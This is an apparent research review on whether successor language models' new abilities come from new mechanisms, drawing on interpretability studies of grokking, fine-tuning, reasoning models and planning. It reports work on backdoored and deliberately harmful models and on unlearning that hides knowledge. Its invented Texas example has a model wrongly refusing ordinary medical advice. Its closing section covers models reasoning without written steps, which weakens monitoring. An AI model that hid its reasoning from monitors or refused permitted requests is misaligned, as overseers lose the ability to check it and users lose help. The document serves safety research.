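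Induction heads are the clearest support for premise 2, because a new component produced a new ability within a short stretch of training. They are a less worrying precedent for successor models, since they form so early that practically every modern language model has them, and researchers can expect to find them in a new model.

### In modular addition, the circuit came before the jump

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that $100+20$ gives 7. The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. Then its performance on the unseen pairs quickly became nearly perfect, a delayed jump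 that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered the finished network and found that it adds numbers by combining waves. It represents each input $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for a few frequencies $w$, each a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then uses identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over those frequencies. Every wave reaches its peak when $c$ is the right answer, whereas for wrong answers the waves partly cancel.

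Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could look for it earlier in training. At each stage they removed the important frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on. Removing them would barely affect a network that had only memorised the answers. The network was memorising for about the first 1,400 passes through the training data. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was increasingly relying on the new circuit, although its score on unseen pairs barely moved. That score jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit.

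The network did gain a new component, as premise 2 predicts, but most of it formed before the jump. The network failed on new sums at both pass 3,000 and pass 9,000, although by pass 9,000 it already contained most of a working adding circuit. The example is very artificial, though. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later.

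Nanda and colleagues could detect the hidden progress only because they already knew the finished algorithm, which also limits the method's usefulness to anyone worried about the next model.

### Capacity and luck

A larger model may have room for a circuit that does not fit in a smaller one. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that requires a transformer to have a minimum number of layers, which rises with the problem's difficulty. Changing the metric cannot remove a jump in ability that comes from reaching this minimum.

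A network with room for a circuit does not always learn it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. With three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded and others still failed, with few in between. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually. The most common result, which a developer training one model of each size will usually see, jumped from failure to success at a larger size than the smallest at which any run succeeded.

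These results count against both sides of the earlier dispute. The two groups of runs remained separate under a continuous measure of error, so the metric did not create the jumps. But the model size at which a jump appears is a poor guide to the size at which the mechanism becomes possible. If a successor can do something its predecessor could not, the predecessor may have had enough capacity to learn it but failed to because of an unlucky initialization.

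Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Chinese model, in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The group near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. Much of a jump on this exam can therefore come from learning to give a valid answer, which reveals knowledge the model already had.

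### Features that change while the score stays flat

While these studies follow one circuit or one score, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed thousands of features through the training of three language models with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer at several checkpoints and studied grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

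For each feature, they estimated the effect $e_j$ that removing it at checkpoint $j$ would have on the model's preference for the right verb. With three checkpoints, the share of the feature's importance that falls at checkpoint $j$ is

$$\frac{|e_j|}{|e_1|+|e_2|+|e_3|} .$$

Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion, and stayed there until training ended at 286 billion. The features behind that performance kept changing. The examples below show how their importance was split across three checkpoints.

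| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied on particular words and fragments early in training and more on grammatical categories later. BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, also began with separate features for some constructions in different languages and later replaced many of them with features that work across several languages.

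The preposition feature became important long after the model had mastered the task. Premise 2 links new mechanisms to new capabilities, but here new mechanisms appeared without any new capability that the test could detect. A safety team that examined only a successor's new abilities would miss changes like this, and an old explanation of how the model handles agreement would become outdated while the model's score stayed the same. The features used for agreement look less stable than the name circuit that Tigges and colleagues followed through Pythia's training, where the algorithm persisted while the heads changed. However, a feature is a much smaller unit than an algorithm.

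However, these shares measure how much the model uses a feature for one task, not whether the feature exists. The preposition feature may already have served some other purpose at 4 billion tokens, in which case the later change would be a new combination of existing features. Bayazit and colleagues also studied only one layer, labelled features by hand, and estimated the effects of removing features instead of testing every removal directly.

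Their method partly provides what Olah asked for in 2021, a way to detect such changes without knowing beforehand which behaviour would change. They chose checkpoints partly by comparing the model's activations over time, which can reveal a shift that doesn't appear in the score. In OLMo 1B, activations kept changing long after accuracy levelled off at about 33 billion tokens. But they measured this on prompts about grammar, so they still had to choose which kind of behaviour to examine.

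### The quantization model

A model's overall loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows, even though individual abilities can arrive in jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation in which a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. The paper is also the source of the idea that networks learn skills in order of how often those skills help to predict text. On this account, each new skill lowers the loss in a small jump, and thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

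Suppose the skill ranked $k$ is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

If every skill takes up the same amount of the network, the number of skills learned, $n$, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and loss falls as a power of model size. Researchers observe this pattern in language models, with an exponent $\alpha$ of around 0.08.

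Taken literally, the model predicts that a network ten times as large would have ten times as many skills, so nine in ten of its skills would be new. With $\alpha = 0.08$, the rarest new skill would be useful about one-twelfth as often as the rarest old one. All the new skills together would remove only about 17 per cent of the remaining loss, so the larger network's average performance on ordinary text would barely reflect them.

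Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with many subtasks of different frequencies, and small networks trained on it behaved much as the theory predicts. In the Pythia language models, some tokens became predictable suddenly as model size increased, which is consistent with each depending on a single skill. Others became predictable gradually, perhaps because they depend on several skills.

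Later work supports the idea that some skills are discrete. Zhao and colleagues found that successes and failures formed separate groups, as one would expect if a model either has a skill or lacks it. But in the same experiments, models of equal size trained on the same data differed in what they learned, which is evidence against skills being learned in a fixed order. Frequency also can't be the only thing that determines the order, because a shallow network will lack a common skill that needs many layers. In the quantization model, skills only accumulate, whereas the features that Bayazit and colleagues followed also faded and merged.

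*On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) complicates the theory in a way that affects premise 4. In experiments on an artificial task, some narrow skills were much easier to learn after training on a broad range of data, because they depended on simpler skills. If real language models are similar, many of the rare skills that a successor adds will build on common ones, which researchers are more likely to have explained already.

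### Telling a new component from a crossed threshold

Several signs suggest that an old mechanism has passed a threshold. The older model's partial results improve steadily before the jump, its failures are scattered over many steps, and it sometimes succeeds with a better prompt or more attempts. A low score by itself is weak evidence that a mechanism is missing. When Xu tested GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary, the right name was its top prediction only 13 per cent of the time, although researchers had reverse engineered a circuit for that very task in the same model. (The researchers who found the circuit had reported much better performance, so Xu's prompts may have been harder for it.)

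A new component is more likely if the older model always fails at the same point, whatever the metric or prompt, and if its architecture cannot support the computation, just as an ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads. The decisive test is still to look for the mechanism inside both models and ablate it, as in the ten-digit addition example. Researchers should also examine earlier checkpoints, since the modular-addition circuit grew for thousands of training passes before it showed in the score.

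On this evidence, premise 2 holds for some capabilities but not in general, and the size of a jump is a poor guide to whether it holds. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's results on single tasks suggest that much of the improvement came from carrying out familiar steps more reliably. The Astra models' original security research looks most like a new ability, but it may combine skills that GPT-5.6 Sol already had, such as writing code and testing hypotheses.

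## New skills built from existing parts

Many of the abilities that distinguish a new release come from the later stages of its training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training the same weights further on conversations, programming tasks or worked problems. They usually keep a copy of the base model, so researchers can check whether an ability that appeared during fine-tuning needed parts that the base model lacked. In most of the cases they have studied, fine-tuning relied heavily on existing parts, which is the strongest evidence against premise 2, that new capabilities rest on new mechanisms.

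### Early studies of fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues (2024) found the circuit that Llama-7B, an early Meta model, uses to track which object is in which box, and looked for it in fine-tuned versions of the model. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did better at the task, although their new training data had nothing to do with boxes. These versions used essentially the same circuit as the base model, but its parts worked more accurately.

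Jain and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* They used artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities a network had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changed those abilities. It usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an existing ability. Some wrappers occupied only a few weights or neurons, and removing those made the network lose the new skill and use the old one again.

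In both studies, the network already had an ability that suited the new task. In *An Empirical Study of Task and Feature Correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2026) studied the reuse of part of a network for a different task. Accuracy on the new task rose steadily with the correlation between the two tasks, and they suggest that people who reuse networks successfully may just be lucky in their choice of task. Premise 2 is therefore most likely to hold for abilities that are not closely related to any learned in pretraining, which the early studies did not test.

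### Backtracking

Reasoning models are a harder test because their new ability looks substantial. Developers train these models to write out their working at length before answering, and the models do much better than their base models at mathematics and programming. They also backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another, often after writing "Wait".

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made from it. They collected the reasoning model's working on 300 prompts and had another model, GPT-4o, mark each place where it backtracked. Then they computed a steering vector from activations in layer 10:

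$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}.$$

The best results came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

Ward and colleagues computed $v$ twice from the same texts, once with the reasoning model's activations and once with the base model's. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

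So the base model already represented something that tends to precede a change of mind in a text, and fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response. Ward and colleagues don't know what that something is, but it isn't simply the word "wait", because the vector from the base model doesn't directly make that word more likely. The direction is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. They have probably found one of several signals, and they studied only one reasoning model.

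### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a base model given the right prompting at the right moments should perform almost as well as the reasoning model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), using nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

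They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It had only 5 to 15 entries, so each one had to stand for a broad kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each kind of step, they then trained a vector that steers the base model towards what the reasoning model would write next.

They then built a hybrid. The base model writes the text, and the reasoning model runs alongside it. Whenever the two disagree about the next token, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step that the reasoning model is taking, and the matching vector steers the base model. The measure of success is the share of the reasoning model's advantage that the hybrid recovers:

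$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid score} - \text{base score}}{\text{reasoning score} - \text{base score}} .$$

On MATH500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 95.8 per cent, its base model 61.1 and the hybrid 81.8. The hybrid therefore recovered about 60 per cent of the gap between the other two. GSM8K, the other test in the table, consists of easier word problems.

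| Reasoning model | Further training | Recovery on GSM8K | Recovery on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% |
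| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% |

The kind of training made a large difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. In distillation, it learns to imitate a stronger model's written working. When a third set of problems is included, the hybrids recovered on average 76 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but only about 8 per cent of that from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for distillation, a figure that includes QwQ-32B. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones.

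The conclusion about reinforcement learning is well supported for easy problems. Steering changed only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. But on MATH500, the two larger models' hybrids recovered only 50 and 60 per cent. Something else, possibly new mechanisms, accounts for the rest.

The conclusion about distillation is less secure, because low recovery may only mean that the steering method failed, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Recovery was about zero for the R1-Distill 8B model, yet Ward and colleagues found a direction in that model inherited from its base. Both results make sense if distillation kept the old direction but added a new connection from it to backtracking, since steering the base model cannot reproduce a behaviour that depends on a connection the base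 model lacks.

QwQ-32B was trained both by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked examples, and its hybrid did about as badly as those of the large distilled models. Evidence from models trained by reinforcement learning alone may therefore be a poor guide to a commercial model that also learned from worked examples.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Venhoff and colleagues' work bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started it by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at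 least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them once in a hundred attempts. It scores 1 per cent with one attempt per problem but 92 per cent with 256. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on one problem to 60 per cent and lowers the other to zero, the new model scores 30 per cent with one attempt but at most 50 per cent with any number of attempts. The new model is far more useful, even though it can solve only one of the two problems.

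Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

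With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model got 25 of them right, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that the base models could plausibly have produced the trained models' working. Distillation, however, let models solve problems that their base models could not.

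*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones.

There is good reason to expect the order to matter, because reinforcement learning of this kind uses only the model's own attempts, and the model can't learn how to succeed from a problem it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98 per cent of the time it will fail all 16 attempts in a set of 16. Practice on easier problems could raise that success rate enough for training on the hard one to start working. After many such stages, a model might solve problems that its base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts, even if no single stage added much that was new.

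Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction could overcome the limit they found. One of their programming models had trained for only 832 steps on about 12,000 problems, so their results are weak evidence about what much longer training does to a frontier model.

As with sudden jumps, scores alone cannot show whether premise 2 is true, because a base model's rare success might come from a different method that produces similar written steps. The hybrids are more direct evidence, and they suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly reuses existing mechanisms, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

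### The same neurons before and after

Fine-tuning leaves the numbering of a model's neurons unchanged, so researchers can also compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Others had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data, or had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. In these models, fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons had acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours from the weights.

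Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", fine-tuning meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which resembles Jain and colleagues' wrappers. A model can therefore fail tests of an ability while keeping most of the mechanism behind it, and a later version could seem to gain a new ability when it has only lost whatever was hiding the old one.

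However, these deliberately faulty models may be unusually easy to study. Narrow fine-tuning can leave such a strong trace that the model's activations reveal the subject of the training even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removes most of that trace. Developers of commercial models use much broader data, so the changes in a real successor may be harder to find.

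### Old dictionaries in fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning mostly reuses old parts, a dictionary trained on the base model should still work on the fine-tuned model. In one test, researchers applied existing dictionaries for two base models, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions of those models. One was a version of Google's Gemma-2B fine-tuned to write Python code, and the other was a version of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, fine-tuned on mathematics.

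| Measure | Gemma-2B, base | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations that the dictionary explains | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Entries that were never active | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.64% |

The Mistral dictionary carried over almost intact, with its features active on nearly the same tokens in both versions of the model and an average correlation of 0.96. The Gemma dictionary failed on the fine-tuned version. Its score for explained variation was negative, which means that its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation every time. Nearly half of its entries had never been active on the base model's text, and almost all of those became active in the fine-tuned version. Even so,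 about a tenth of a sample of ordinary Gemma features kept a correlation above 0.8.

The difference probably has little to do with code and mathematics. The Python version of Gemma was trained from the chat version, not directly from the base model, and the chat version's weights differ unusually much from the base model's. One commenter suggested that Google might have distilled the two separately from larger models. The problem was also visible in a simple comparison of activations, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for the two Mistral models and 0.67 for the Gemma models. Researchers could run this check on any further-trained successor before relying on an old dictionary.

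Mistral's good result is also limited, because the test used the same kind of general text the dictionaries were trained on, with no special emphasis on mathematics. It shows that the old dictionary still describes what the model did before, but not whether it contains whatever the model needs for its improved mathematics. When a dictionary stops working, a little more training on the new model's activations can often repair it, but someone then has to check whether the old labels still fit.

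### Known parts in an unknown arrangement

A defender of the pessimistic argument can accept nearly all of this and still object that a list of known parts does not describe a new program made from them. All software uses the same few basic instructions, and knowing them is not enough to know what a particular program does. On this view, "new mechanism" in premise 2 should include a new arrangement of old parts.

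The studies of reasoning models support this objection. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the base model already had the direction but never used it to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids needed the reasoning model to choose each kind of step. When the researchers kept the trained vectors but chose among them at random, recovery in two of the pairs fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on choosing the right step at the right time, which the reasoning model had learned in fine-tuning.

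An invented example shows how old labels can stay correct and still mislead. Suppose researchers have explained two circuits in a base model. One maps a city to its state. This is realistic, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that small sets of neurons perform this step and that steering them changes the model's answer. The other circuit makes the model refuse harmful requests. Let $h$ be the strength of the model's "harmful request" feature and $t$ the strength of its "Texas" feature, and suppose the model refuses when

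$$h + wt > 1 .$$

In the base model, the connection $w$ from "Texas" to refusal is zero, so refusal depends only on harmfulness. The fine-tuning data happens to include many refusals to people in Texan cities who asked for medical advice, and training raises $w$ to 0.8. A harmless question about the dose of a common painkiller has $h = 0.3$. If the user mentions living in Boston, $t = 0$, so the total is 0.3 and the model answers. If the user mentions Dallas, the city circuit activates "Texas" with $t = 1$, so the total is $0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$ and the model refuses. The fine-tuned model therefore withholds ordinary medical advice from people in Texas, even if they name only their city.

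No one would expect this from either description, "maps a city to its state" or "refuses harmful requests." A safety team that repeated its old tests on each circuit would probably find nothing wrong, because suppressing "Texas" would still change which capital the model names, and the refusal circuit would still stop harmful requests. A complete list of the model's features would also be the same before and after fine-tuning, because only a connection has changed. A thousand features have 999,000 possible one-way connections between them, so checking every combination in advance is impractical even for a small part of a large model.

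Descriptions of individual neurons have a similar limit. When a neuron has several roles, Tigges and colleagues distinguish them by how it interacts with other components. A new connection could therefore give a neuron a role missing from its old description, even if its own weights stay the same.

The objection makes premise 2 defensible by widening it, but this weakens premise 4, which is less convincing for new combinations. In the example, a researcher who noticed the odd refusals could trace them to a feature already labeled "Texas" and would understand the problem almost at once. Without the earlier work, the researcher would first have to find out what the feature represented and what the refusal circuit did.

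The old labels help less if nobody notices the refusals, because researchers would then have to search for the changed connection without knowing what it does. They can compare the fine-tuned weights with the base model's, but fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights a little, and most of those changes may be harmless. Shone and Dunlap showed through auditing that this kind of search can work on models with a deliberately planted fault. Nobody yet knows how well it works on a commercial release with thousands of intended changes.

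### Models trained afresh

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that developers trained further, where the old parts were still in place. Reusing those parts takes less training than building replacements, so we should expect some reuse. A successor trained from random weights has no old parts to reuse.

In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, Lin compared a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on a new task with a GPT-2 trained on it from scratch. The task, adapted from neuroscience, required a context-dependent decision that the pretrained model had not been trained to make. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its existing representations, especially in later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed different mechanisms that were more specific to the task.

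Lin's comparison exaggerates the problem for successor models, because a real successor trained from random weights also learns from huge amounts of general text before any fine-tuning. It will probably form broad representations of its own, many of them similar to its predecessor's, and build later skills on those. But in the Texas example, researchers could no longer look for a changed connection, because the successor's connections would have no earlier versions to compare them with.

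Fine-tuning studies also cannot show how abilities arise during pretraining. If a successor is better at mathematics because its pretraining was longer or used better data, its base model already has the improvement, and comparing that base model with its fine-tuned version will not show where the improvement came from.

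## Planning, unspoken reasoning and awareness of being tested

Researchers have most carefully compared mechanisms that do harmless things, such as adding numbers or choosing the right name. The pessimistic argument is mainly about abilities that would make a successor harder to oversee, like planning further ahead, reasoning without writing down its steps or recognising when people are testing it. If these abilities are also new, explanations of older models may not cover them. Whether they are new depends on whether earlier models had simpler versions. It also matters whether labels from those models would have revealed the ability and, if not, what did.

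### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the second line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and built the line towards it. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the researchers expected the first strategy and set out to show that the model did not plan.

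The researchers traced backwards from the word "rabbit" in the output to find which features had contributed to it. They found that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

This did not prove that the model was planning, because a network can represent something without using it. The researchers changed the features at the line break and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also switched on "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line changed along with the last one, so the model had been fitting the line to a word it had already chosen.

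An old label for the "rabbit" feature would have been correct but not very helpful. Someone who had studied the feature on ordinary text would have labelled it "rabbit", which doesn't suggest poetry or planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that similar features in Qwen3 models seem simply to represent a word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. To discover the plan, someone had to notice that the feature was active several words early and test what it was doing there.

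The researchers found the plan by tracing causes back from an output, even though their original hypothesis was wrong and the labels did not reveal it. It helped that they had chosen rhyme, where a plan has an obvious target in the last word of the line, whereas a plan to gain someone's trust over a long conversation has no single word to trace back from.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers found planning in other neural networks before they found it in language models. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They examined the network alone to find out whether it had learned to look ahead without the search.

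Leela is a transformer that processes each square of the chessboard much as a language model processes a token. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a similar position that had a different best move, and measured how much this worsened Leela's choice of move. In some positions, the choice depended unusually heavily on the squares of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. The researchers also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of future moves to the squares of earlier ones. In positions where Leela rated a single line of play as best, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

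One hypothesis from the chess work carries over to Haiku: a network may represent a later choice and use it to make an earlier one. The work's labels and locations would not help find the plan in Haiku, which has no chess squares. The chess result also shows that an ability can be new to language models but already known from another kind of network.

### How planning varies with model size

To find out whether planning appears suddenly, researchers need models of several sizes whose internals they can inspect. Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a strict definition of planning. In forward planning, the model represents a future word, and that representation causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before the planned word so that it will fit. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent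 "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from giving the answer. But the model would write "is" next either way, so this is only forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task requires both kinds of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model must already be planning to write "accountant". They looked for features that represented the planned word before the model had written the article.

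| Qwen3 models | When the right article is "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always write "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Improve with size | Far more active when the model succeeds than when it fails |
| 14B | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active whether it succeeds or fails |

On a related task, the smaller models, those below 14 billion parameters, could compute the planned word but did not use it to choose the verb. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

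Hanna and Ameisen then changed the strength of the planning features. Setting them to zero made models less likely to write a correct "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, whereas boosting random features did not. The middle-sized models therefore had a working mechanism but often activated it too weakly.

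When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". This tested whether the direction for "accountant" might just happen to resemble the direction for "an", in which case boosting one would produce the other without any planning.

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen3 models did less of this than Haiku. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. It usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect when a line of poetry is about to end made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this strategy in Haiku.

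Hanna and Ameisen also tried to change the rhyme in advance by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different sound. The larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. A model steered towards the new sound was as likely to reach it from the original half-finished line as from the changed one.

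Other studies find signs of planning in more models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered models with differences between activations, a much simpler method, and found implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations and measured how much better they did at the line break than at the first word of the new line. This advantage rose steadily in Google's Gemma 3 family, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clear only in the largest model of each family.

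The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different standards for what counts as planning. A classifier shows that information about the rhyme is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Steering shows that a representation affects what the model writes, but Hanna and Ameisen's couplets show that it can change a line without the model building that line around the new word. Quite small models plan by the weaker standards, but by the strictest one, planning was only beginning to appear at 14 billion parameters.

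The larger Qwen3 models therefore strengthened a kind of planning that the middle-sized ones already had, which undermines old explanations much less than a new component would. But Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning circuit, and they expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with the tasks that matter most for predicting text. A successor could therefore plan in a new area with a circuit that nobody has studied. Researchers would know to look for features for a target that activate other features that prepare the way for it, but they would still have to find the circuit.

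All of this concerns plans a few words long. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3, and chose simple tasks because models of this size struggle with harder ones. They suggest that circuit tracing could be extended to hidden goals by tracing back from a general action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, instead of from one word. Until somebody does this on a capable model, the idea that long plans grow out of short ones remains an extrapolation.

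### Unspoken reasoning

Developers can monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but that text reveals less as the model becomes able to work out more without writing. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, as the institute had predicted in May. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they anticipated.

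One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times estimate difficulty for people. A model may recognise at once something that a student has to derive, so the result does not show that GPT-6 Astra carried out 40 minutes' worth of steps.

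Unspoken reasoning has a clear, simple precursor in Haiku, which gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas without writing that step down. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model from another company, has circuits for this kind of reasoning that look similar to Claude's. Old labels help in such cases because the unspoken step is an ordinary concept such as "Texas".

A model's ability to work without written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, also seems to grow as it gets better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models can do more without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error that developers track routinely. Later training through reinforcement learning or on text written by other models can instead increase a model's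 control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI's researchers treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

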